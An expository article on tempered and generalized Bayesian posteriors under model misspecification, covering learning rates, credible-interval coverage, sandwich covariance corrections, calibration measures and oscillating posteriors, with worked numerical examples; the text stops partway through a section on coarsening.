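# Tempered posteriors and calibrated uncertainty when the true world lies outside the model

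## Bayesian updating when no hypothesis is exactly true

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the data arise and updates them with each observation. The method has an exact justification when one of the hypotheses is true. Often they are all false, and the reasoner can still become almost certain of one of them. The best-known remedy is tempering, which raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power, usually below 1, to weaken each update. People have hoped tempering would give them error bars of the right width, beliefs that settle down instead of swinging about, or forecasts whose probabilities match how often the forecast events happen, but a method can achieve one of these without the others.

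### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Take a coin and two hypotheses about it. Under "fair" it lands heads half the time, and under "loaded" it lands heads 80% of the time. The *prior* is the probability a reasoner gives each hypothesis before any toss. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the tosses that actually occurred. The *posterior* is the reasoner's probability for the hypothesis afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

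posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / Z

Z is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay appeared in 1763, though Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, trace its familiar form to Laplace in 1774.

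In most applications, each hypothesis is a possible value of a parameter θ, which is an unknown number or list of numbers, and the posterior is a curve over those values. A 95% *credible interval* is a range of θ with 95% posterior probability.

To forecast new data, a Bayesian averages all the hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability. This average is called the *posterior predictive*. If the posterior assigns 70% to the coin being fair and 30% to it being loaded, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 59%. As Knoblauch and colleagues point out, this averaging guards against overconfidence about the single best value of θ and often improves prediction substantially.

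### When the truth is not on the list

Now suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so neither hypothesis is true. Statisticians call such a set of hypotheses a *misspecified model*, meaning that no value of θ gives exactly the process that produced the data.

When every hypothesis under consideration is false, Bayes' rule can still make a reasoner nearly certain of one of them. For example, a coin might land heads 60% of the time while the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it is fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time. If the reasoner starts from even odds and observes 60 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favor of the fair coin. Another 100 tosses with the same share of heads raise the odds to about 22 million to 1.

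A poor prior is a much milder problem. A reasoner who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "loaded" would favour "fair" by nearly 5 to 1 after the first 100 tosses and by 22,000 to 1 after 200. The tosses wash the bad start away. They cannot supply a likelihood that nobody wrote down, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, draws the same contrast for models with a fixed number of parameters: the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, while collecting more data generally does nothing for a wrong likelihood. (The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which no data can revive. Leaving the 60% coin off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero.)

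Adding the missing hypothesis works for a coin. For harder problems, Jewson notes that very flexible models exist, but that they require more computation, are harder to interpret, and may still be misspecified.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an AI system that is part of the world it models can never have an exactly true hypothesis about that world. This conflicts with *realizability*, the assumption that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. The agent is smaller than its environment, and to model the environment in every detail it would also have to model itself in every detail, which would take a self-model as big as the whole agent. The paper contrasts this agent with AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent whose prior covers every computable environment, and which avoids the problem only because no computer could run it.

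Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, have reached a similar view. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive all of it nor represent the best action for every state. On this view, bigger computers do not obviously help, because the world becomes more complex as the computing power in it grows. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalize the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). They treat the agent as a finite automaton running inside an unbounded environment, such as Conway's Game of Life, and prove that some sequences of inputs and outputs are always beyond the agent, whatever its size.

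That theorem shows that every embedded agent has limits, but not that the regularities needed for a particular job lie outside them. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that a small agent might have the right physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Such an agent cannot compute the likelihood of its true hypothesis, so it cannot use Bayes' rule exactly to update that hypothesis's probability. For a system that reasons about the world at large, it is safer to assume that the model is misspecified.

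Even without realizability, Bayesian updating limits how much worse a reasoner's forecasts can be than those of any hypothesis it considers. Score a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, summed over all observations, so that lower is better. The Bayesian mixture gives any sequence of data at least prior(h) times the probability that h gives it, so its total score can exceed that of h by at most log(1/prior(h)). A hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand can therefore beat the mixture by at most 6.9 (in natural logarithms) over the entire future. This regret bound compares the reasoner only with the hypotheses on its list. The coin reasoner soon forecasts as well as "fair" does, but "fair" gives 50% to something that happens 60% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures: miscalibrated probabilities, bad estimates of averages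 and of hidden variables, and a posterior that oscillates forever. Several safety proofs for AI systems assume realizability.

### The closest hypothesis

Why "fair" and not "loaded"? The answer lies in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For a true process P and a hypothesis h it is

KL(P, h) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × log( P(x) / h(x) )

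The divergence is zero when h matches P exactly and positive otherwise. For the 60% coin, it is 0.020 to "fair" and 0.105 to "loaded". Each toss moves the log odds by the difference, about 0.085, on average. A hundred tosses move the log odds by about 8.5, and e^8.5 is roughly the 4,700 in the example.

The *closest hypothesis* is the one with the smallest divergence from the true process, and statisticians call its parameter value "pseudo-true". Under suitable regularity conditions, posterior probability gathers around this hypothesis as data accumulate. This is called *concentration*, and it fails in some misspecified models.

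The hypothesis that is closest in this sense may not be closest in the way a user cares about. The penalty for giving almost no probability to something that then happens is unbounded, so, as Jewson explains, one outlier or a small change in the tails of the model can shift the answer a good deal. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, add that the closest parameter value often has no real-world meaning. But in a standard class of models that includes the Poisson distribution for counts, it does, because the closest hypothesis has the correct mean even when everything else about it is wrong.

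### Tempering the update

A *tempered posterior* uses a weakened or strengthened likelihood:

posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h)^η / Z

where Z is again whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The power η is the *learning rate*, and η = 1 is ordinary Bayes. Other names for the result are power posterior, fractional posterior and generalised posterior.

If two hypotheses have even prior odds and the evidence favours one of them 9 to 1, ordinary Bayes (η = 1) gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. At η = 0.5 the likelihood ratio is replaced by its square root, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%. At η = 0 the evidence has no effect and the posterior equals the prior. As η grows very large, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis fits the data best.

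A learning rate of one half has the same effect as counting each observation as half an observation. The 100 coin tosses now give odds of about 68 to 1 for "fair" instead of 4,700 to 1. Tempering only slows the move towards this false hypothesis, and after 200 tosses the tempered reasoner is exactly as sure of it as the ordinary one was after 100. A lower rate is not always safer either. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, warn that setting the rate too low overstates the uncertainty, just as setting it too high understates it.

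Neural network researchers usually describe tempering with a *temperature* T, the inverse of the power, and often apply it to both the prior and the likelihood. A *cold posterior* has T below 1 and is sharper than the ordinary posterior, while a *warm posterior* has T above 1 and is more spread out. Tempering the prior as well as the likelihood can change the conclusion. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 against a hypothesis and the evidence favours it 9 to 1. Ordinary Bayes gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. Halving the power on the likelihood alone gives 3 to 4, or 43%, so the hypothesis is now less likely than not. Halving it on both gives 3 to 2, or 60%.

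### A justification that needs no true hypothesis

Bayes' rule is usually justified by treating the likelihood as the actual probability of the data given θ. If no θ produced the data, that justification fails and it is unclear what the posterior means. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) proposes an answer by recasting the rule as an optimisation problem. Knoblauch and colleagues credit the underlying mathematics to Csiszár and, independently, Donsker and Varadhan in 1975, and say that Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988.

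Let q be any candidate distribution of belief over θ. Score it by adding two costs. One is the expected loss: the average, under q, of a loss ℓ(θ, x) that measures how badly θ fits the data x. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior π, a charge for moving away from earlier beliefs. The best q minimises

(average of ℓ(θ, x) under q) + KL(q, π)

The distribution q that minimizes the expected loss plus the divergence of q from the prior π is proportional to π(θ) × exp(−ℓ(θ, x)). Written as one average of logarithms, that sum equals the divergence of q from this solution, plus a constant that does not depend on q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the sum is smallest when q is the solution. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, then exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood and the result is Bayes' rule. Without the divergence from the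 prior, q would put all its probability on the single best-fitting θ.

Bissiri and colleagues justify using Kullback-Leibler divergence to penalize distance from the prior by requiring *coherence*, which means that a reasoner must reach the same beliefs whether the data arrive all at once or in pieces. They prove that, among the measures of divergence they consider, only Kullback-Leibler meets this requirement. The argument does not assume that any hypothesis is true. The prior and the posterior are beliefs about which θ has the smallest expected loss, and when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, that θ is the hypothesis closest to the truth. The loss need not come from a probability model. For example, a reasoner who wants to learn the median of a population can use the absolute distance between θ and each observation as the loss, without modeling how the data arose.

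This generality leaves one constant free, the learning rate, which multiplies the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten does not change the θ that minimises it, but it makes the posterior after 10 observations as sharp as it would otherwise be after 100. Coherence does not determine the learning rate, because the updates agree with one another for any fixed value.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the weight η is free when the likelihood is misspecified. In 2013, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker left the weight open for general losses but held that the log-likelihood has a fixed scale, even when the model is wrong. Holmes and Walker later wrote that misspecification itself introduces the free parameter, and Wu and Martin read the argument the same way. The later position seems better, because the reason for setting η to 1 is the claim that the likelihood is the true probability of the data.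 Without that claim, the log-likelihood is one loss among many, and its scale has no special status. The variational argument therefore allows tempering but doesn't favor any value of η. Jewson adds that the posterior is valid under misspecification only for someone who accepts this way of scoring beliefs.

### Other things called temperature

Two other procedures share the name and much of the algebra. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, treat both.

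*Temperature scaling* adjusts the output of a classifier, a system that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of labels. An engineer raises each probability to a power β and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, the same numbers as in the Bayesian example. The engineer chooses the β that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels in a fresh set of labelled cases. Scaling does not change the ranking of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. David Cox used the idea in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended it for neural networks as the simplest and fastest of the remedies it compared, and often the most effective.

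The *sampling temperature* of a text generator applies the same formula to the probabilities of the next word or word fragment. A user usually sets it by hand, without labelled data, to make the text more or less random. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain, but they dispute the common belief that it makes generated text more diverse.

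Tempering a posterior changes how much weight each hypothesis gets before the reasoner averages their forecasts, while temperature scaling adjusts the resulting forecast. In the coin example, neither would help a reasoner who has settled on "fair", because raising two probabilities of one half to any power and rescaling them still gives one half each.

### Coverage and calibration

The word "calibrated" covers two properties that come apart as soon as the model is wrong.

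*Coverage* is the share of 95% credible intervals that contain their target when we draw many datasets from the true process and compute an interval from each. Under misspecification, the target is the closest hypothesis. Wu and Martin stress that actual coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level.

Holmes and Walker simulated 1,000 counts with mean 3.33 and variance 14.44 and fitted a Poisson model, in which the variance always equals the mean. The fitted model matches the mean but greatly understates the variance, so its posterior for the mean is less than half as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 65% of the time.

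A forecaster has *predictive calibration* if, for every probability they use, events given that probability happen that often. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when they forecast a 60% chance of rain. The Poisson model also fails this test. About 23% of counts in the simulated process are zero, but the closest Poisson hypothesis gives zero a probability of less than 4%. A learning rate below 1 can widen the interval for the mean until its coverage is right, but it will do little to improve the forecast of a zero, because every Poisson distribution with a mean near 3.33 gives zero a similarly low probability.

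Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who always announces the long-run average is perfectly calibrated. The *Brier score* can distinguish such a forecaster from a better one. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces 50% every day scores 0.25. Another forecaster can sort the days into a group where it rains 90% of the time and a group where it rains 10% of the time, and announces those probabilities. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. Because the score depends on the forecaster's knowledge as well as calibration, a bad score may mean only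 that the events are hard to predict.

*Expected calibration error* measures calibration alone. It is the average gap between a forecast probability and how often events given that probability occur. For a language model, the forecast is often its *stated confidence*, the probability of being right that it outputs when prompted. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin (*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, 2026). If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gaps are 15 points and zero, and the error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

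The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, going from 10 bins to 20 changed the error by up to about 13% of its value. The model's stated confidence levels clustered at a few round figures such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly put many of them in a different bin. Dropping the bins does not solve the problem. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate a squared version of this error without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence.

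Calibration error can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts, even when it is computed exactly. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on half the days, has zero calibration error. If the forecaster instead says 50.001% on the days when it will rain and 49.999% on the days when it will not, the forecasts have barely changed and have, if anything, improved. But the error rises to about 50 percentage points, because it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second.

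All these measures also average over some population of cases. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated across all patients but miscalibrated for a small group with a certain medical history. The same weakness appears under *distribution shift*, when the mix of cases changes after testing. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

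## Theory: when a learning rate gives credible intervals the right width

With enough data, the posterior for a few parameters is close to a normal distribution, or bell curve, whether or not the model is true. If the model is false, the curve still centers on the hypothesis closest to the truth, but it can be much too narrow or much too wide. Changing the learning rate widens or narrows the curve without moving its center. For a single parameter, the right rate gives 95% credible intervals 95% coverage in large samples. For several parameters, there may be no single rate that does this, because each parameter can need a different amount of widening or narrowing.

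### Posterior spread and sampling spread

The large-sample result goes back to Laplace in 1820 and is now called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended it to false models. They assume a fixed number of parameters, a log-likelihood that varies smoothly with θ, a single closest hypothesis θ\*, data that can rule out distant values of θ, and a prior that is continuous and positive near θ\*. As observations accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the value of θ that best fits the data, and θ̂ approaches θ\*. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved versions that drop the technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave in θ, meaning they never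 curve upward.

Two matrices determine whether the width is right. One is the *curvature*, which measures how fast the average fit worsens as θ moves away from θ\*:

V = −(average second derivative of log p(x | θ) at θ\*)

The average runs over observations x from the true process. The other matrix depends on the *score* s(x), the gradient of log p(x | θ) at θ\*. It gives the direction in which θ would have to move to make x more probable. Scores average to zero at θ\*, but they differ from one observation to the next, and the *score covariance* measures how much:

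K = average of s(x) s(x)ᵀ

With a single parameter, V is just a number and K is the variance of the score.

With n observations, the posterior has covariance V⁻¹/n because the log-likelihood near its peak is almost a parabola with curvature nV, and the exponential of a downward parabola is a normal curve. The prior hardly varies over such a narrow region, so it can be ignored. A learning rate of η multiplies the curvature by η, so the tempered posterior has covariance V⁻¹/(ηn).

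Coverage depends on something else, namely how far θ̂ lands from θ\* when we draw one dataset after another. In each dataset θ̂ is the point where the scores average to zero. If the average score at θ\* happens to be off by some amount, θ̂ moves by V⁻¹ times that amount. The average score has covariance K/n, so

covariance of θ̂ = V⁻¹ K V⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance* because K lies between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is true, K equals V, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹/n and credible intervals have their stated coverage. Otherwise, K and V can differ by any amount, and Kleijn and van der Vaart conclude that credible sets are correctly centered but may be far too narrow or far too wide.

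### One parameter

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the mean of some quantity and assumes that observations are normal with variance 1, when their variance is really 4. The closest hypothesis has the correct mean. The score of an observation is its deviation from the mean, so K = 4, while V = 1.

With 100 observations and a flat prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 95% credible interval extends 0.196 on either side of the sample mean. But the sample mean varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.2. The interval contains the true mean only when the sample mean is within 0.196 of it, or 0.98 of the sample mean's standard deviations, which happens about 67% of the time.

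At η = 1/4 the posterior standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the interval extends 0.392 each way, and coverage is 95%. Wu and Martin's general rule for this model is to set η to the assumed variance divided by the true variance. For any one-parameter model, the ideal rate is V/K. In the Poisson example from Holmes and Walker, this is 3.33/14.44, or about 0.23.

More data does not improve coverage without tempering. With 10,000 observations, both standard deviations are ten times smaller, but coverage is still 67%. If the true variance were 1/4, the untempered interval would instead be too wide, at twice the correct width, and would contain the mean 99.99% of the time. The analyst would then need η = 4 to bring coverage down to 95%. The variance of forecasts for new observations stays near 1 at either learning rate.

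The same reasoning works when the analyst has a loss function but no probability model. Wang and Martin (2019), in *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, estimated the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of another. They used squared error as the loss and chose η so that intervals would have the right coverage. For large samples, they suggest matching the posterior variance to the variance of the standard estimate, which takes less computation. They compared their intervals with those from a Bayesian model that assumes some transformation makes both groups' scores normal. In three simulated settings that broke this assumption, with 125 scores per group, their 95% intervals had coverage of 93 to 94%, while the Bayesian model's intervals had coverage of 80 to 89%.

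### Several parameters

Suppose an analyst takes 100 readings from each of two instruments, which measure different quantities, and assumes a noise variance of 1 for both. The true variance is 4 for instrument A and 1/4 for instrument B. The ordinary posterior then gives credible intervals that are too narrow for A's quantity and too wide for B's. Correcting the widths requires a learning rate of 1/4 for A and 4 for B.

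| Learning rate η | Coverage for A | Coverage for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.47 | 85% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 67% | 99.99% |
| 2.125 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |

No η in the table gives 95% coverage in both columns. At η = 0.25 the interval for B is four times as wide as necessary, and at η = 4 the interval for A misses its target more than half the time.

Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state the exact condition under which one number is enough: the score covariance must be proportional to the curvature. To see why, set the tempered posterior's covariance equal to the sandwich:

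V⁻¹/η = V⁻¹ K V⁻¹

Multiplying by V on both sides gives K = V/η. So K must be a scalar multiple of V, and η must be the reciprocal of that scalar. For the two instruments, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1 in V but 4 and 1/4 in K, so K is not a multiple of V.

An analyst who has to use one rate must decide which errors to accept. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) compares formulas for the best compromise. They agree when there is one parameter but can disagree sharply when there are more. For the two instruments, an older formula, Fisher information matching, amounts to averaging the ideal rates of 1/4 and 4, which gives η = 2.125. This makes the posterior for A even more overconfident than ordinary Bayes does. Two formulas that Onizuka derives amount to averaging the variances and then inverting the result, and both give 0.47. The analyst could also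 use the lowest ideal rate, 0.25, and accept that every other interval will be too wide. This protects against overconfidence, which is often the more dangerous error, but discards much of the information in the data about B.

An analyst with separate instruments can temper each instrument's readings at its own rate, but this is not possible in a regression, because every observation bears on every coefficient. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations from a linear regression with an intercept and two slopes. Their model assumed constant noise, but the true noise grew with the size of the predictors. Ordinary Bayesian 95% intervals covered the intercept 96% of the time and each slope 87% of the time.

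The theory predicts these numbers closely. In this setup the score variance equals the curvature for the intercept and is 5/3 times the curvature for each slope, which implies coverage of 95% and 87%. A learning rate of 3/5 would bring the slopes' coverage up to 95%, but it would also raise the intercept's to about 99%. This conflict is milder than the one between the two instruments, and many analysts would accept it.

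Sometimes the condition holds with many parameters at once. A Poisson regression relates the logarithm of an expected count to a set of predictors. If every count's variance is really ψ times its mean, and not equal to it as the model assumes, then K is ψ times V, and η = 1/ψ corrects all the coefficients together. Frazier and colleagues generated counts of roughly this kind with ψ = 1.5 and either 10 or 20 coefficients. They tried a method by Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson that estimates ψ and tempers by its inverse. Across the coefficients they list, its coverage ran from 93 to 97%, while ordinary Bayes ranged from 86 to 97%. (They used 100 datasets for each case, so each figure could easily be off by two or three points.)

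A single learning rate thus works well when the model misjudges the noise by the same factor everywhere, but fails when the error affects some parameters more than others. An analyst who does not know what is wrong with the model has little reason to expect a uniform error.

### Rescaling the posterior with a matrix

When each direction needs a different amount of stretching, a matrix can replace the single learning rate. Most Bayesian software represents a posterior by thousands of random draws of θ, which the analyst can move afterward. *The open-faced sandwich adjustment for MCMC using estimating functions* (Shaby, 2012) proposes a way to do this when the likelihood is unknown, fragile or too slow to compute. It multiplies each draw's deviation from the center by a matrix chosen so that the draws' covariance equals the sandwich covariance. Shaby reported accurate intervals in two simulations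 and applied the method to bird sightings from the citizen science project eBird.

Tamano and Tomo extend this into what they call *location-scale calibration*. Each draw becomes

new draw = θ̂ + Ω × (old draw − posterior mean)

Ω = S^(1/2) × P^(−1/2)

Here S is an estimate of the sandwich covariance and P is the covariance of the original draws. In the one-parameter example, S^(1/2) is 0.2 and P^(1/2) is 0.1, so Ω = 2 and every draw ends up twice as far from the center. If the analyst had started with η = 1/4, P^(1/2) would already be 0.2 and Ω would be 1; with η = 4, Ω would be 4. The adjustment cancels the effect of the learning rate, and Tamano and Tomo prove that in large samples the calibrated posterior is the same for every η within any fixed range that excludes zero.

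They tested this on 200 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups of five related observations and a few very large errors. They fitted one regression coefficient with a loss that limits the influence of large errors, at twenty learning rates from 0.01 to 100. The coverage of the original 95% intervals fell from 100% at the lowest rate to 10.5% at the highest, as their average width shrank from 2.07 to 0.02. After calibration, coverage stayed between 96.5% and 97.0% and the average width stayed near 0.19 at all twenty rates. This is convincing evidence that η stops mattering after calibration. But with one coefficient, Ω is a single number, so the experiment did not test the case that needs a matrix.

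The calibrated intervals also closely matched those from a non-Bayesian sandwich calculation, which had 97.0% coverage. This follows from the theory, since in large samples the prior has no influence and the posterior has the covariance the analyst gave it. Keeping draws is mostly a convenience, because an analyst can compute any smooth function of the parameters for each draw and read off an interval without working out derivatives.

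The method depends on estimating K well. If observations come in related groups, the analyst has to compute K from the groups, because treating related observations as independent gives the wrong value for how much an estimate varies. The theorem also requires that the number of parameters stay fixed as data accumulate and that V be invertible. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition, since they can have more parameters than observations and many parameter settings produce the same outputs.

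A related correction by Ulrich Müller replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance. Frazier and colleagues object that the replacement is no longer the result of updating a prior, that it needs second derivatives that may be hard to compute, and that a normal curve is a poor substitute for a posterior with several peaks. It can also give probability to impossible values, such as a negative variance. Moving the draws keeps more of the posterior's original shape, but Tamano and Tomo acknowledge that their method can also push draws outside the permitted range. In the regression with uneven noise, Müller's correction raised the coverage of the slopes from 87% to between 91% and 93%. In the Poisson regression with 20 coefficients, its coverage was as low as 87%.

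### Building the right width into the update

Frazier and colleagues prefer to change the loss, so that the update itself produces the sandwich covariance. For each value of θ, let m(θ) be the average gradient of the original loss over the n observations, and let W(θ) be the sample covariance of the individual gradients. Their *asymptotically calibrated posterior* is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × |W(θ)|^(−1/2) × exp( −(n/2) × m(θ)ᵀ W(θ)⁻¹ m(θ) )

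where |W| is the determinant of W. At the value of θ that minimizes the loss, the average gradient is zero. The formula gives high probability to values of θ at which the average gradient is close to zero, and it judges closeness by how much the average would vary by chance.

In the example with the wrong variance, the gradient for an observation x is θ − x, so m(θ) is θ minus the sample mean and W is the sample variance, about 4. The posterior is then normal around the sample mean with variance 4/n. Ordinary Bayes needed η = 1/4 to produce this variance, but this posterior has it at η = 1 because it takes the variance from the data, not the model.

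The construction also removes the need for a free learning rate. Multiplying the original loss by ten multiplies m by ten and W by a hundred, so the expression in the exponent does not change. Frazier and colleagues prove that if η = 1 and the loss has a single minimizer, credible sets have the correct coverage in large samples for any fixed number of parameters. In their regression with uneven noise, coverage was between 96 and 97% for the intercept and both slopes.

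A poor model can have correct coverage and still give less precise estimates than a better one. In the same study, a model that included the correct form of the uneven noise gave intervals for the slopes with about 95% coverage, and its posterior variance was 0.014, against 0.020 for the calibrated posterior. An analyst who can find and fix what is wrong with the model will learn more from the same data.

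The calibrated posterior also lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required, so updating on the data in pieces can lead to different beliefs from updating on all of it at once. Frazier and colleagues reply that every existing method for calibrating such posteriors shares this defect. Another drawback is that the gradient can be zero in several places, including at a local worst fit, and the posterior can then have a peak at each of them. For that case, Frazier and colleagues show how to build a valid credible region as a union of separate pieces.

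In *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026) propose a newer method that has no learning rate. It applies to models for counts and other discrete data whose probabilities are known only up to a constant that is impractical to compute. For each θ, the method finds the most nearly equal weights on the observations that make the weighted average of the loss gradient zero. The product of these weights replaces the likelihood, so a value of θ that requires very unequal weights receives little probability. They prove that this posterior also has the sandwich covariance in large samples, whether or not the model is true.

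### The quantity inside the interval

All these guarantees concern coverage of the value of θ that minimizes the expected loss, which is the closest hypothesis when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. In the examples with a wrong noise variance, the closest hypothesis had the correct mean or slopes, so an interval for it was also an interval for the true mean or slopes. Other errors move the closest hypothesis away from the quantity of interest, and changing the interval's width does not correct this. Frazier and colleagues quote the statistician David Freedman's warning that the parameters of a wrong model may be "meaningless – except perhaps as descriptive statistics".

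In one of their simulations, each dataset had 100 observations, about 90% from a normal distribution centered on −1 and the rest from contamination centered on 5. The aim was to recover the −1, using a single normal distribution with variance 1 as the model. The closest hypothesis in that model is centered on −0.4, the average of the whole mixture. Ordinary Bayesian 95% intervals contained −1 in only 2% of datasets. A learning rate of about 0.23 would widen the intervals enough to contain −0.4 in 95% of datasets, but they would still contain −1 in only about one in five, and almost never with 1,000 observations.

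A different loss, which gives little weight to observations far from the rest, roughly corrected the posterior's center. Its minimizer is close to −1, and the resulting posterior was off by only about 0.1 on average. The posterior's intervals contained −1 in 83% of datasets when the learning rate was chosen by the method the loss's inventors recommend. Frazier and colleagues' calibrated posterior, using the same loss, corrected the width and raised the figure to 94%.

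The prior can also move the target. In Tamano and Tomo's experiment, the coefficient that generated the data was 2, but the loss included a penalty that pulled the estimate toward zero and did not fade as data accumulated. This moved the target to 0.816. The intervals covered that value 97% of the time, but they were about 0.19 wide and far from 2.

Wu and Martin wanted to estimate the smallest improvement in a diagnostic measure at which patients are more likely than not to report feeling better. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the threshold is the point where the curve crosses 50%. When the true curve had a different shape, the fitted curve crossed 50% in the wrong place. None of the four algorithms they tried for choosing η from data could correct for strong misspecification of this kind. Even in the mildest case, coverage got worse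 as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong threshold. They then replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts how often a threshold misclassifies patients. The true threshold minimizes that loss, and a suitably chosen learning rate brought coverage back to 95%.

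## Theory: whether tempered beliefs settle down

The results on interval width assume that the posterior concentrates on a single closest hypothesis. If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior can swing between them forever, and a fixed learning rate below 1 only delays the swings. If the model contains infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior can stay concentrated on bad ones no matter how much data arrives, but a lower learning rate can fix this.

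### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of "60%" by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Each toss is therefore equally likely to move the log odds up or down by 0.405, and after n tosses their standard deviation is 0.405 × √n.

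After 100 tosses the standard deviation of the log odds is about 4. Log odds of 2.94 correspond to a probability of 95%, so a surplus of eight heads or eight tails puts one hypothesis above 95%, which happens in 48% of runs. After 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is about 40, and one hypothesis is above 95% in 94% of runs. The leading hypothesis can still change, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. The reasoner therefore switches indefinitely between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other, although the waits tend to get longer.

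Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed in general that when the model is false, several hypotheses may remain and the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. When the model is true, the posterior converges to a single point, the true value. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, describes the case where several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth as a central challenge that is still partly open, even for only three hypotheses.

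With η = 0.1, each toss moves the log odds by 0.0405, and their standard deviation after 100 tosses is only 0.4, so neither hypothesis gets near 95%. But after 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 4 again, and the tempered reasoner is as unstable as the ordinary one after 100. Because the swings grow with the square root of the number of tosses, cutting the learning rate to a tenth means it takes a hundred times as many tosses to produce swings of the same size. That delay may be enough for an analyst with a small dataset, but no fixed rate above zero removes the swings.

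### Coarsening, or a cap on the evidence

The swings die out if the learning rate falls fast enough as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derive such a rate from an assumption about how the data were corrupted. They assume that ideal data come from some hypothesis in the model and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted copy. They then condition on the ideal data lying within some distance R of the observed data, whereas ordinary Bayes conditions on the two being identical. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the empirical frequencies of the two datasets. Because R is unknown, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

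The chance that R exceeds a distance D is then exp(−αD). With a lot of data, the ideal frequencies nearly match the hypothesis that produced them, so the *coarsened posterior* is approximately

prior(θ) × exp( −α × D(θ) )

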